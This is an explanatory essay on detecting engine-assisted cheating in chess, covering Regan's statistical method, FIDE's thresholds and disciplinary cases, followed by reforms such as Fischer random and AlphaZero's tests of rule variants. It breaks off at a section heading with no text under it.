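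The real figures are close to those in the example. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, an article for tournament arbiters, reports that a player rated near 2100 should choose the same move as Stockfish 16 about 50 times in 100. Between ratings of 1400 and 2800, the expected share rises only from 39% to 61%. Many positions have one obvious move that almost everyone finds. If a fifth of positions are like this, the share in the rest ranges from about 25% to just over 50%.

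To check that the model does not give honest play too many high scores, Regan ran millions of trials on "Frankenstein players" assembled from randomly chosen games. The z-scores followed the normal bell curve at all rating levels. This is the method's most important test because all the odds below depend on it.

### Screening and the full test

The method has two stages. The first screens everyone in a tournament, and its results can be ready within an hour of the games. It starts at move 9 to skip the opening, and measures how often each player's moves matched the engine's and how much value the other moves lost. It then converts the result to a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, the same as for the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. Regan calls this score the Raw Outlier Index.

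Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, treats a screening score of 65 as an amber alert, 70 as orange and 75 as red, and prefers to have about 100 moves, or four games, before screening a player. A score of 65 occurs naturally about once in 750 cases, so one or two are normal at an event as large as the Chess Olympiad. In 2023 the screening gave a 75 to a player rated in the 1400s who had scored only 4 points from 9 games and so would have gained little by cheating.

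The arbiter can use a screening score to decide where to focus attention or whether a complaint deserves a closer look. Someone who checks a rival's games at home with an engine often counts a move as a match if the engine ranked it first at any point during its search. This inflates the total, because the engine's top choice can change as it searches. The screening analyzes every game to the same extent and counts only the engine's final choice. Regan suggests that the arbiter may dismiss the complaint if the score is below 60 and there is no more specific evidence.

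The second stage, the full test, takes hours of computation per game. The screening compares a player with broad averages, whereas the full test works out the probabilities for the particular positions that the player faced. FIDE's regulations name three measurements:

- Move-Matching counts how often the player chose the engine's first choice.
- Equal-top value also counts moves that the engine rated as equal to its first choice.
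- Average Scaled Difference measures how much value the player's moves lost on average, with a scaling that reduces the weight of errors made when the game is already lopsided.

Each of the three gives a z-score, and FIDE uses a combination of them as the overall z-score. According to Regan, the most common result is that a suspicious player had unusually easy choices. In a series of forced captures and recaptures, for example, any player will match the engine many times. The full test allows for these matches, so a player with a screening score above 65 often gets an ordinary z-score.

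Regan has resisted making the full test available on demand at tournaments because he wants to slow what he calls a "rush to judgment". The delay protects honest players from hasty accusations, but a cheat may collect the prize before the test is run.

### Thresholds and the burden of proof

FIDE sets different thresholds for online and in-person chess, and a lower figure for cases with other evidence.

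| Situation | z-score | Natural frequency in fair play |
|---|---|---|
| In person, statistics alone | 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Online, statistics alone | 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 |
| Either, in support of other evidence | 2.50 | 1 in 161 |

A z-score above 5.00 in person or 4.25 online creates a presumption of cheating. If FIDE's Fair Play Commission then starts proceedings, the player has to prove their innocence. This reverses the usual burden of proof, and it is hard to see how a player could prove that they did not receive a signal. In practice, the defence would have to challenge the calculation, for instance by showing that the player's rating was out of date.

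A score of 2.50 has a much weaker role. It creates no presumption, and officials may use it only to support other evidence. That evidence does not have to be physical, although people often describe it that way. For online games, the regulations mention video, the opinions of grandmasters and "situational factors". A phone found in a player's shoe would be independent of the z-score, but a grandmaster's suspicion about the moves is not, because the score was calculated from the same moves.

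In a 2022 talk, Regan explained why a z-score as low as 2.50 can be enough when an arbiter finds a phone on a player. Very few honest players carry a phone during a game, and even fewer also reach that score. Green trainers may be just as rare, but they would not have the same effect, because they have nothing to do with cheating and anyone who looks hard enough can find something odd about every player. Regan's intermediate case is a player who wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather and had a z-score of 3.29, which occurs about once in 2,000 fair cases. If ten players a year dress like that, an innocent one would reach this score about once in 200 years. If officials keep a list of ten such oddities, it would happen about once in 20 years.

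The thresholds for statistical evidence alone are meant to meet "comfortable satisfaction", the standard of proof that the Court of Arbitration for Sport applies. Regan interprets this as 99% to 99.9% confidence and prefers 99.5%, or one wrong decision in 200. A z-score of 5 represents far more than 99.9%, but the thresholds are that strict because cheating is rare.

### What a z-score of 3.54 means

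Regan's example is a player with a z-score of 3.54. A fair player reaches that score about once in 5,000 cases. It is tempting to conclude that the player is 5,000 times more likely to be guilty than innocent, but this confuses the chance of the score given innocence with the chance of innocence given the score. To get from one to the other, one needs to know how common cheating is. Bayes' rule gives the probability of cheating as

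P = πs / (πs + (1 − π)α)

where π is the share of players who cheat, s is the chance that a cheat scores at least 3.54, and α is the chance that a fair player does, here 1 in 5,000.

Regan estimates that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 players at in-person tournaments cheat, which means one or two cheats among 10,000 players. About two of the fair players will score 3.54 or more by luck. If every cheat also scores that high, the probability that a high scorer cheated is 1 in 3 with one cheat and 1 in 2 with two. Online, Regan estimates that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 players cheat, or 50 to 200 among 10,000. Luck still accounts for only about two of the high scores, so the same score online is almost conclusive evidence of cheating.

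The calculation assumes that every cheat would score this high, but someone who takes only occasional advice might not. The last column shows the result if only one cheat in ten reaches 3.54.

| Setting | Share who cheat | Probability of cheating if s = 1 | If s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 5% |
| In person | 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 9% |
| Online | 1 in 200 | 96% | 72% |
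| Online | 1 in 50 | 99% | 91% |

In a 2022 talk, Regan mistakenly argues that a test can miss most cheats without weakening the evidence against the players it flags. He considers a z-score of 4 online, which a fair player reaches about once in 30,000 cases. If 2% of players cheat, 30,000 players include 600 cheats and about one fair player who reaches that score by luck, so he puts the odds that a flagged player cheated at 600 to 1. He says that if the test catches only 10% of cheats, the chance that it flags the lucky player also falls to a tenth, so the odds stay the same. But 1 in 30,000 is already the chance that the test flags a fair player, and catching fewer cheats doesn't lower it. The odds should be 60 to 1, a 98% chance that the player cheated, which falls short of Regan's own standard of comfortable satisfaction.

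The number of false alarms also depends on how many players officials test. Regan puts the number of individual performances in FIDE events with prizes at nearly 100,000 a year. Among that many fair performances, about 20 a year would reach 3.54, three would reach 4, and one would reach 4.25. A fair performance would reach 5 only about once in 35 years, which is the best argument for the in-person threshold. However, testing more players also catches more cheats. If officials test everyone and use the right value of π, the percentages in the table do not change.

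The odds change if someone searches a player's history for the most suspicious stretch. Over 20 tournaments, a fair player has about a 1 in 250 chance of reaching 3.54 at least once. With a cheating rate of 1 in 5,000, the probability of guilt then falls from 50% to about 5%, even if every cheat would be caught. Online accusers often overlook this because they usually start from a remarkable result.

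### How common cheating is

All of these percentages depend on estimates of how many players cheat, and the latest estimates come mostly from Regan himself. His arbiters' article, written in 2025 or later, gives a rate of 1 in 10,000, perhaps closer to 1 in 5,000, for in-person chess and 1% to 2% for online chess. He gave almost the same ranges in 2022, with a question mark after the in-person one. He thinks the online rate is higher among children.

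Regan bases these figures on his experience and his screening. A player who gets one hint in each game would leave almost no trace in either, so the figures estimate how many people cheat heavily enough to be noticed. If the true in-person rate were 1 in 500, a score of 3.54 would mean a 91% probability of cheating instead of 50%. This assumes that the additional cheats scored as high as the known ones, which they probably did not, because high scores would have made them easy to find.

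The same uncertainty affects the official thresholds. FIDE describes a score of 4.25 in online play as giving odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play. That figure follows if 1% of online players cheat, since 94,000 divided by 100 is 940. In a supervised event with cameras, cheating should be rarer, which would lower the odds that a player with the same score cheated.

### Where the method is weak

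The method works well against a weak player who copies an engine all the time, but poorly against a strong player who needs help once per game. For example, a grandmaster might normally match the engine on 60 of 100 moves, with a standard deviation of 4.9. If he gets one hint in each of four games, in positions where he had a 25% chance of finding the move himself, he gains three matches on average, which adds 0.6 to his z-score. He would need about 85 matches to reach a z-score of 5 from matching alone. The test of lost value might show somewhat more if each hint avoided a serious mistake, but it would still average that effect over all the other moves.

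Regan acknowledges that he accepted lower sensitivity to get a method whose results he could explain to a tribunal and that would not fail on unfamiliar data, as he thinks neural networks tend to do. He also points to the lower threshold of 2.50 for cases with other evidence. The grandmaster with four hints would not reach even that threshold, so searching players is the only real defence against him.

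The test can also err in the opposite direction, making honest, fast-improving juniors look guilty. The model bases its expected match rate on the player's rating, and a child's rating can lag far behind the child's strength. Between 1400 and 2800, the expected match rate rises by about 1.6 percentage points for every 100 rating points. A junior underrated by 300 points should therefore produce nearly five extra matches in 100 moves, or about 0.9 on the z-scale. Over 16 games and 400 moves, the excess grows to 19 matches while the standard deviation only doubles to 10, so the average z-score for such a junior playing honestly would be about 1.9. By this rough calculation, which ignores Regan's downward correction, more than a quarter of these juniors would pass 2.50 and about one in a thousand would pass 5.00.

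Regan's answer is to estimate the junior's current strength instead of using the official rating. The problem became acute during the pandemic, when young players kept improving online while their official ratings stood still. He devised what he calls a "back of the envelope" formula for their growth and reports that it held up for over two years with one small revision for preteens. In October 2022 he also limited its projections above a rating of 2000. He would have preferred to use studies of how young players' ratings normally develop, but few existed. A junior's z-score therefore depends on the growth formula as well as the model that computes the score, and the formula was developed over a much shorter time.

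Online platforms have more information than FIDE. Besides the moves, they record clicks, the time spent on each move, and whether the player switched to another window. If move quality gives one z-score and this behaviour gives another, and the two are independent and equally important, Regan combines them as

z = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

Two scores of 3.5, neither sufficient alone, combine to 4.95, which occurs by chance about once in 2.7 million cases.

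The platforms generally keep their methods secret so that cheats can't learn what to avoid, so accused players can't check the calculation and outsiders can't tell how often it is wrong. Regan has published papers on his model and prefers explainable methods even if they are somewhat less powerful, which makes his method easier for others to criticize. FIDE still depends on a single approved method and mostly on a single expert. The regulations allow other methods, and a second, independent method would make a presumption of guilt easier to defend.

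### Players caught with phones

The best-known sanctions in chess did not depend on thresholds. In FIDE's *Case no. 2/2026* (2026), arbiters searched a low-rated minor after the fifth round of the 2025 Ljubljana Chess Festival and found a phone in his shoe with the position from his game open on Chess.com. Regan had analysed the games, but FIDE's ethics judges considered his report irrelevant because the player had been caught "red-handed". They took the player's age and clean record into account, and held it against him that he never answered the investigators.

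The judges compared the case with three earlier ones, all involving grandmasters.

| Player | Finding | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Gaioz Nigalidze, case of 2015 | Phone hidden in a toilet cubicle | Three-year ban, title revoked |
| Igors Rausis, case of 2019 | Repeated violations | Six-year ban, title revoked |
| Kirill Shevchenko, case of 2024 | Phone used during play | Three-year ban, title revoked |
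| The minor in Ljubljana, case of 2026 | Phone hidden in a shoe | Two-year ban |

In July 2019, somebody photographed Rausis, then 58 and rated close to 2700, with a phone in a toilet at a tournament in Strasbourg, and he admitted in writing that he had used it during a game. According to ChessBase's *FIDE announces final decision on Shevchenko's case*, one year of Shevchenko's ban was suspended, so he was free to play again from 19 October 2026, as an untitled player.

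A ban of two or three years is short for a chess career, but losing the grandmaster title is a lasting penalty. Neither sanction seems likely to deter someone who thinks they have almost no chance of being caught. Shevchenko's phone had also turned up in a toilet cubicle, at the Spanish team championship in October 2024, so in all four cases discovery depended on an arbiter or somebody else looking in a toilet or a shoe.

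In September 2020 a 13-year-old South Korean Go professional used an engine in an online tournament game against a much higher-ranked opponent. She admitted it, and the Korea Baduk Association suspended her for a year.

### Suspicion without a device

Cases without a phone or a confession have been much harder to decide. In October 2016 the Japan Shogi Association suspended Hiroyuki Miura three days before he was due to play for the Ryuo title, one of the two most prestigious in shogi. Colleagues had noticed that he often left his seat during games and that his moves resembled an engine's. The association's formal reason was that he had not submitted the paperwork for a leave of absence. Another player replaced him in the match.

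The association then appointed an independent committee under a former prosecutor general. In December 2016 the committee reported that it had found no evidence that Miura had cheated. It found no trace of cheating on his devices, and it determined that a long absence that had aroused suspicion during one game had not happened. It also rejected the match rates as proof, because other professionals had comparable ones. The association apologised, its president resigned, and in 2017 it reached a settlement with Miura, who had already missed the title match.

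The committee considered the suspension unavoidable because the match was about to begin and the suspicion was already known. The officials deserve some sympathy, but the schedule influenced their choice more than the evidence did. The Shogi Association is also run by its own professionals, so Miura's competitors were judging him. FIDE partly avoids this problem by having a Fair Play Commission investigate and a separate ethics chamber decide, but this doesn't remove the pressure of time.

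In September 2022 Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat Magnus Carlsen in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day and later said publicly that he believed Niemann had cheated more than he admitted. Niemann had acknowledged cheating in some online games when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person. He sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million in October 2022. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2023, and the parties settled that August. The case ended without a suspension, and Chess.com, which had closed Niemann's account, let him play again.

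FIDE's investigators did not establish that Niemann cheated in person, and its ethics chamber never sanctioned him for it. He was still competing in 2026. In December 2023 the chamber fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but acquitted him of making a reckless accusation.

His fast rise had made many people suspicious. Regan's 2024 slides cite the controversy over his climb from 2465 to 2700 to show that the field lacked good data on how quickly young players normally improve. Without such data, an unusual career is weak evidence for or against cheating.

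### When the accuser is on trial

FIDE also punishes "reckless or manifestly unfounded" accusations of cheating. It automatically treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if its only basis is that the accused played better than their rating. A player may report a suspicion privately to an arbiter during a tournament, or file a written complaint afterwards. Complaints and investigations remain confidential until the Fair Play Commission has finished.

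Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik made his suspicions public instead. From September 2023 he posted statistics on social media about players in Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly blitz tournament, which he called "Cheating Tuesdays". He published lists of names and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. His main targets included the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky and the Czech grandmaster David Navara. Navara told FIDE that the accusations had led to panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29, and FIDE's management filed a complaint against Kramnik the following month. The Fair Play Commission also filed a complaint and mentioned Naroditsky's death for context, without claiming that Kramnik had caused it.

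FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), the decision on the two complaints, summarises how the commission's experts assessed Kramnik's statistics. The experts included Regan, Jeff Sonas, and the economist and grandmaster David Smerdon. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games or in those of Hikaru Nakamura, another player under suspicion. Smerdon applied Kramnik's parameters to the 50 best blitz players on Chess.com and found that their winning streaks were consistent with chance.

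Long winning streaks are less remarkable than they look because online players play so many games. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of winning each game against weaker opponents. The probability that a run of at least 40 wins begins at any particular game is 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1 in 680, where 0.1 is the chance of not winning the previous game. Over 10,000 games, the player can expect about 15 such runs. Kramnik replied that he was looking for "overperforming" streaks, not winning ones. His measure would need the same correction for the number of games, and he hadn't disclosed enough of his method for anyone to check whether he had made it.

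For this reason, the three judges concluded that the experts had not definitively shown his system to be unreliable. They still found him guilty, because even a reliable system would not have entitled him to name suspects in public. They pointed out that nobody who runs an anti-cheating system, including Regan and the platforms, publishes such data about named individuals.

The judges unanimously found him guilty of only two offences, cyberbullying and failing to behave as a role model. A majority also found him guilty of six others, including making reckless accusations and failing to cooperate with investigators. The judges rejected three more charges. The chairman, Khaled Arfa, dissented on the reckless accusations. He argued that publishing statistics is not an accusation, just as Carlsen's withdrawal was not, and that several leading players had voiced similar concerns about cheating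 in Titled Tuesday. The majority judged the posts by how a reasonable reader would understand them and required grounds for suspecting each player.

The majority's position is stronger. Even if many people cheat online, that is little evidence that any particular player does. If 2% of the participants in a tournament cheat, a list of twelve names chosen on that basis alone would contain 0.24 cheats on average. But Kramnik had a legitimate complaint about the alternative. He said that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored his requests for an investigation, and the judges acknowledged that his offers to cooperate with FIDE had come to nothing. When platforms keep their methods secret and federations keep complaints confidential, a player who reports a suspicion may never learn whether anyone investigated it.

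On 3 July 2026 the chamber banned Kramnik for two years from FIDE competitions and official roles, with the second year suspended during three years of probation. It also ordered him to do twelve months of unpaid work for the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000. Kramnik appealed, and in September he announced that he was suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 in damages. The Court of Arbitration for Sport scheduled the appeal hearing for 4 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026).

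## Changing the game so that memorised machine analysis counts for less

Banning engines during play doesn't stop players from memorising engine analysis at home, so organisers, promoters and some leading players have tried to make memorisation less useful. They have shuffled the pieces before each game, shortened the games and, so far mostly in simulations, changed the rules for moving the pieces.

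### How large the problem is

Opening preparation is the set of moves that a player works out before a game, now mostly with an engine, and plays from memory. According to TechSpot, masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves this way, following lines that both players know are equal if neither makes a mistake. Because both have used much the same software, their preparation tends to match. The players may not have to find a move for themselves until about move 16, in a position that the engine has already scored near 0.00. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) points out that some games end before either player has left home preparation.

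The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls uncritical preparation "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays the engine's top choice. It works until the opponent makes a move the player hasn't prepared for, and then the player has to handle a position he may never have understood.

Critics usually cite the 2018 world championship match between Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana of the United States. All twelve classical games, more than 50 hours of play, were drawn, and faster tie-break games decided the title. But twelve games between two almost equal players are a small sample, and larger counts give different results.

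The Canadian player Qiyu Zhou, writing for ChessBase, counted 78,468 games between players rated above 2600 from 1971 to August 2017. White won 29%, Black won 18% and 53% were draws. Draws were most common before anyone had a useful engine, at 75% in 1976 and 70% in 1984, and their share stayed near 50% from 1993 onward.

*Is Classical Chess Dead From Draws?* (SmarterChess, 2018) examined 2,096 classical games between players rated 2750 or more, played from 2008 to November 2018. The share of draws rose over that period. If the true rate had been constant, a trend this strong would appear in only about 6 of 100,000 samples. The trend persisted after an adjustment for the players' ratings, and the twelve draws of the 2018 world championship match are too few to have caused it.

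Draws have probably become more common among the top few dozen players in classical games, but not in professional chess as a whole. Zhou's count probably misses this rise because it mixes classical games with rapid and blitz, which became more common over the period and in which players make more mistakes. Her rating threshold also became less selective, letting in 180 games in 1971 and 5,429 in 2016, when far more players had reached 2600. The SmarterChess figures avoid both problems, though they stop in 2018.

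Neither count shows that preparation is the cause. Players who make fewer mistakes draw more often even if they have memorised nothing. According to a post on Lichess, draws between equally rated players become more common as ratings rise, partly because players above 2700 spend hours on openings, but better play would have the same effect. Measuring the problem directly would require counting the moves that players make from memory.

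### How Fischer random works

In 1792 the Dutch enthusiast Philip Julius van Zuylen van Nijevelt proposed shuffling the chess pieces to get players thinking again. The former world champion Bobby Fischer, working with Susan Polgar, produced the modern version in 1996. The pawns start on their usual squares. White's other pieces are placed at random on the back rank, except that the bishops must be on opposite-coloured squares and the king must be between the rooks. Black's pieces mirror White's.

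Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, counts the possible starting positions. One bishop can go on any of the four light squares and the other on any of the four dark ones, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. The queen can go on any of the six remaining squares, and the two knights can then occupy the five squares left in 10 ways. The last three squares must hold rook, king and rook in that order, so the total is 16 × 6 × 10 = 960. If the bishops could share a colour and the king didn't have to stand between the rooks, there would be 5,040.

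Castling takes the king and rook to the same squares as in ordinary chess, wherever they started. Depending on the side, the king ends on the g-file with the rook on the f-file, or on the c-file with the rook on the d-file. For example, a king on f1 and a rook on g1 swap places. As usual, neither piece may have moved before, no other piece may be in the way, and the king may not castle out of, through or into check.

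Players learn the starting position shortly before the game. At the 2022 world championship, they had 15 minutes to study it and could consult a registered assistant (Colodro, 2026, *The road to Weissenhaus*). Organisers must also keep players from using engines during those minutes, because a phone could produce decent opening analysis in that time. For the 2026 championship, FIDE drew a new position at random for each round, excluding number 518, the standard chess position (FIDE, 2026).

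With 959 starting positions, preparing for each one is hardly worthwhile. At one day per position, the work would take more than two and a half years, and a professional who played 100 rounds a year would meet any particular position about once in ten years. Players can still study general patterns, such as how to develop a bishop from the corner, but they can't expect to repeat an engine's moves.

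Shuffling the starting position stops players from relying on memorised engine moves, but it doesn't stop them from secretly consulting an engine during the game. A hidden phone may even help a cheat more in Fischer random than in ordinary chess. In an ordinary game, both players often play the first dozen engine moves from memory, so a cheat gains nothing by looking them up, whereas in a shuffled game the cheat has an advantage from the first move.

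### Whether the 960 positions are fair

Barthelemy had Stockfish 17.1 search all 960 starting positions to a depth of 30 half-moves. White stood better in 959 of them, by 0.33 pawns on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The standard starting position scored +0.28, slightly below the average, so shuffling the pieces changes the first-move advantage little on average. The scores ranged from −0.18, in the only position that favoured Black, to +0.81.

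The extreme scores are unreliable. At depth 10 one position scored +5.89, but by depth 15 the highest score was about +1.16. The position that scored +0.81 at depth 30 scored only about +0.5 at depth 40. An organiser who wanted to exclude the most unfair positions would get a different list at each depth.

Even a level position can be harder to play for one side than for the other. Barthelemy measures the difficulty of a move by the gap Δ between the engine's scores for the best move and the second-best:

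S = log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

S is in bits, and Δ₀ is the smallest difference that a player can reliably notice, which he sets at 0.10 pawns for grandmasters. S is 1 if the two moves are equally good, 0.45 if they differ by 0.10 pawns, and 0.01 if they differ by half a pawn, because the best move should then be obvious. He adds up S over the first ten moves of each side.

By this measure, the total difficulty for both sides ranges from 2.6 to 17.2 bits and averages 9.7. The ordinary starting position scores 11.2. The difference between Black's difficulty and White's ranges from −4.5 to +4.2 bits and is almost unrelated to which side the engine rates as better. The most difficult position is the ordinary one with each knight and the bishop next to it swapped.

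Under the formula, a choice between two equally good moves counts as maximally difficult, although it makes no difference which one the player picks. A position in which only one well-hidden move avoids disaster counts as easy. Barthelemy found, in a thousand online games, that strong blitz players generally think longer when the top two moves are close in value. S is therefore a reasonable measure of hesitation, but a poor measure of how dangerous a position is.

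Organisers can cancel out an unfair position by having each pair of opponents play it twice with colours reversed, as engine testers do with their unbalanced openings, but this doubles the number of games. The 2026 championship instead started all simultaneous games from the same position, so that everyone with White in a given round had the same advantage. This needed no extra games, but it doesn't help a player who gets Black in a bad position, and in a single round-robin of eight players, half have Black four times out of seven. Between humans the effect is probably small, because a typical variation of 0.12 pawns is much smaller than the mistakes people make in a ten-minute game.

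Games between engines would need a much more unbalanced starting position to be decisive. At a search depth of 30, none of Fischer random's 960 starting positions is as lopsided as the openings engine testers use. Correspondence players who switched to Fischer random would probably soon be drawing nearly all their games again. Shuffling the pieces can produce more decisive games only where people have to find their own moves.

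### From Fischer's proposal to an official title

Peter Leko of Hungary, then 17, won the first international Fischer random tournament, in Kanjiza, Serbia. In 2001 he beat Michael Adams in a match at the Chess Classic in Mainz, Germany. The Chess Classic then staged world championships in the format for most of the decade, until it lost its funding. FIDE added the rules to its Laws of Chess in 2008 but did not hold its own championship until 2019, when Wesley So beat Carlsen 13½–2½ in the final. Hikaru Nakamura won the next one, in Reykjavik in 2022.

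Carlsen and the German entrepreneur Jan Henric Buettner then started a private circuit under the name Freestyle Chess. Its 2025 Grand Slam Tour visited Weissenhaus on the Baltic coast, Paris, Karlsruhe, Las Vegas and South Africa. Carlsen won the tour and $805,000, according to McGourty (2026), in *Can Carlsen Claim Another Title?*

The founders wanted to call the winner a world champion without FIDE's approval. Chess.com reporter TarjeiJS (2026) recalls in *Freestyle Chess Partners With FIDE To Stage Official World Championship In February* that Carlsen accused the federation of threatening to exclude the tour's players from the classical world championship and declared himself "at full war with FIDE". The dispute was about who owned the title, and neither side objected to the shuffled pieces.

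Freestyle Chess gave up the title for 2025. FIDE (2026) announced an agreement on 7 January in which the two sides confirmed that no event in any format may be called an official world chess championship without FIDE's written consent. Freestyle Chess also paid the federation, which set aside $50,000 of the payment as prize money for a women's championship.

The joint championship took place in Weissenhaus from 13 to 15 February 2026, with eight players and a prize fund of $300,000. The players first met in a round-robin at 10 minutes each plus 5 seconds a move, and the top four advanced to knockout matches at 25 minutes plus 10 seconds. Carlsen beat Caruana 2.5–1.5 in the final after winning the third game from a lost position (Behrend, 2026, *Magnus Carlsen wins 2026 FIDE Freestyle World Championship*).

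Nakamura, the reigning champion from 2022, declined to play. He had accepted an invitation to the first stage of a year-long tour and learned only days before the announcement that there would be no tour. He objected that the event lasted just three days, had no classical games, offered less than a third of the original prize fund and was now tied to FIDE. He also suspected it was the most hastily arranged world championship in history. McGourty puts the cut in the prize fund at half, compared with the 2025 event at Weissenhaus.

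Besides reducing prestige, the loss of the slow games makes it harder to tell what shuffling the pieces does. If an event also shortens the games, any difference could come from either change. Slow games would have been the better test because preparation and draws are said to do the most harm in them.

The next championship is due at the same resort, with the women's event on 5–7 February 2027 and the open event on 12–14 February. In August, FIDE's *Road to Weissenhaus 2027* (2026) listed five of the eight players in the open event: Carlsen, Caruana, Nodirbek Abdusattorov, Vincent Keymer and Pranav Venkatesh. It assigned the other three places, one each, to an online qualifier from 29 November to 3 December, a weekly online series with a knockout ending on 18 December, and a final online qualifier in early January.

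### Shortening the games

Another response is to play shorter games. After a draining title defence in 2021, which included an eight-hour game, Carlsen declined to defend the classical title again and concentrated on rapid and blitz. TechSpot explains that shorter games produce more errors and make preparation count for less.

Faster games clearly lead to more mistakes. They make it harder to convert a prepared advantage, and easier for the opponent to go wrong after the opening, but they may also make preparation more valuable in one respect. A player who knows the first 15 moves by heart can play them in seconds, while an opponent who has to work them out at the board may use half of his time in a ten-minute game. Faster games therefore probably reduce draws more than they reduce memorisation.

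FIDE has moved some of its most important competitions in this direction. It created the Total Chess World Championship Tour with the organisers of Norway Chess, an annual elite tournament. The tour combines blitz, rapid and "fast classic" games of 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. *Ju Wenjun, Gukesh Among 24 Total Chess World Championship Tour Qualifiers* (2025) puts the prize money at $2.7 million for three tournaments and a final in 2027. The winner and the runner-up will also enter the Candidates, the tournament that selects the challenger for the title in slower, classical chess, according to ChessBase's *Who will become the FIDE World Combined Champion?* (2026). ChessBase's *Qualification paths for 2028 Candidates* (2026) reports that FIDE has dropped the Candidates place it used to award by rating.

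Norway Chess keeps the classical game but adds an Armageddon game after every draw, according to FIDE's *Kong Xiangrui and Savitha Shri B crowned Asian Individual Champions* (2026). In Armageddon, Black starts with less time but wins the contest if the game ends in a draw. Every pairing therefore produces a winner, but players can still repeat 20 prepared moves in the classical game.

### Choosing the second-best move

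Players can choose on their own to leave the main lines. At the 2024 Candidates, the 18-year-old Indian grandmaster Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest and most analysed openings, with a move that engines had long rated as inferior. Leko, who was commentating, said he had not seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to think for himself and lost. Nakamura tried a similar surprise in another game at the tournament but only drew.

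Peter Doggers, who wrote *The Chess Revolution*, told Bloomberg that players had given up about five years earlier on getting a clear advantage from the opening and were "going for surprises" instead. A surprise move that loses a quarter of a pawn against perfect play may gain more than that if it makes the opponent's memorised analysis useless but not the player's own.

But this approach relies on the engine even more heavily. The player needs it to check that the inferior move is playable and to work out the best continuation after each likely reply. Once the game is public, other players can analyse the move overnight, so the surprise loses much of its value. A player who depends on surprises has to keep finding new ones, and probably ends up memorising more than before.

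### Changing the rules of movement

Vladimir Kramnik proposed abolishing castling. Without it, the king can't easily reach safety, so the other pieces have to engage sooner. *Kramnik And AlphaZero* also claims that forcing a draw would be nearly impossible.

Kramnik and DeepMind tested this and eight other changes by training AlphaZero from scratch on each set of rules. Under each set, it played 10,000 games against itself at one second a move and 1,000 at one minute a move. It would otherwise have played nearly the same game every time, so the researchers had it choose the first 20 half-moves at random, with more weight on moves its search favoured.

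The table shows White's score at one minute a move, the number of plausible openings of 20 half-moves compared with ordinary chess, and the value of a knight in pawns. Tomašev and colleagues provide the first two measures, and Doggers reproduces the third in *New AlphaZero Paper Explores Chess Variants*.

| Rule | White's score | Plausible openings | Knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 50.8% | 1 | 3.05 |
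| No castling | 51.3% | 0.4 | 2.97 |
| No castling for ten moves | 50.4% | 0.5 | 3.14 |
| Stalemate wins | 51.1% | 1.5 | 2.95 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 50.8% | 0.5 | 3.10 |
| Pawns may always move two squares (Torpedo) | 54.0% | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Pawns may also move two squares from the third rank (Semi-torpedo) | 50.9% | 21 | 2.72 |
| Pawns may move backwards | 50.1% | 41 | 2.65 |
| Pawns may move sideways | 50.5% | 266 | 1.80 |
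| Pawns move only one square | 50.3% | 32,000 | 2.95 |

Four variants produced fewer draws than ordinary chess at both speeds: no castling, stalemate as a win, Torpedo and Semi-torpedo. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the team's later article, estimates the probability that each variant's true draw rate is lower at 99.9% or more in the fast games and 87% or more in the slow ones. Some of the reductions were small. Counting stalemate as a win, a long-debated reform, reduced draws by 2.4% at one second a move and by 0.8% at one minute.

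AlphaZero drew more often in every variant, including ordinary chess, when it had more time. The new games are probably also draws with best play, and some are just harder to play well. The researchers hope that whatever is difficult for AlphaZero will be difficult for people too, but they present this as a guess.

Variants with fewer draws also tended to favour White. White's lead over Black in wins, calculated from White's score with a draw as half a point, was 1.6 percentage points in ordinary chess, 2.6 without castling and 8 in Torpedo. In Torpedo a knight is also worth a quarter less than usual, so players would have to relearn which exchanges are good. Abolishing castling leaves the piece values almost unchanged, so it is the easiest of these variants for an experienced player to adopt.

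Banning castling is less convincing as a way to reduce memorisation. AlphaZero's analysis yields fewer than half as many plausible openings without castling as in ordinary chess. The ban does add variety after the most popular first move, king's pawn to e4. In ordinary chess, AlphaZero usually answers e4 with the Berlin Defence, a solid line in which White's main reply is to castle. When White can't castle, the number of plausible continuations after e4 rises about fortyfold. But after the quieter first move with the king's knight, the number falls by two thirds.

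No-castling chess has only one starting position, so players can prepare for it as soon as they have a reason to. Kramnik acknowledged this when he predicted more decisive games "until the new theory develops". He expected that to take years, which seems optimistic. According to its developers, AlphaZero can simulate the equivalent of decades of human play in a day, and professionals now own engines of similar strength. In Fischer random, they would have to prepare and remember lines for 959 starting positions.

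Chennai hosted the first no-castling chess tournament in January 2020, and 89% of the games had a winner. The players could not have had much experience with no-castling chess, so the result reflects play when the variant was new and mistakes were probably most common.

### The case against shuffling

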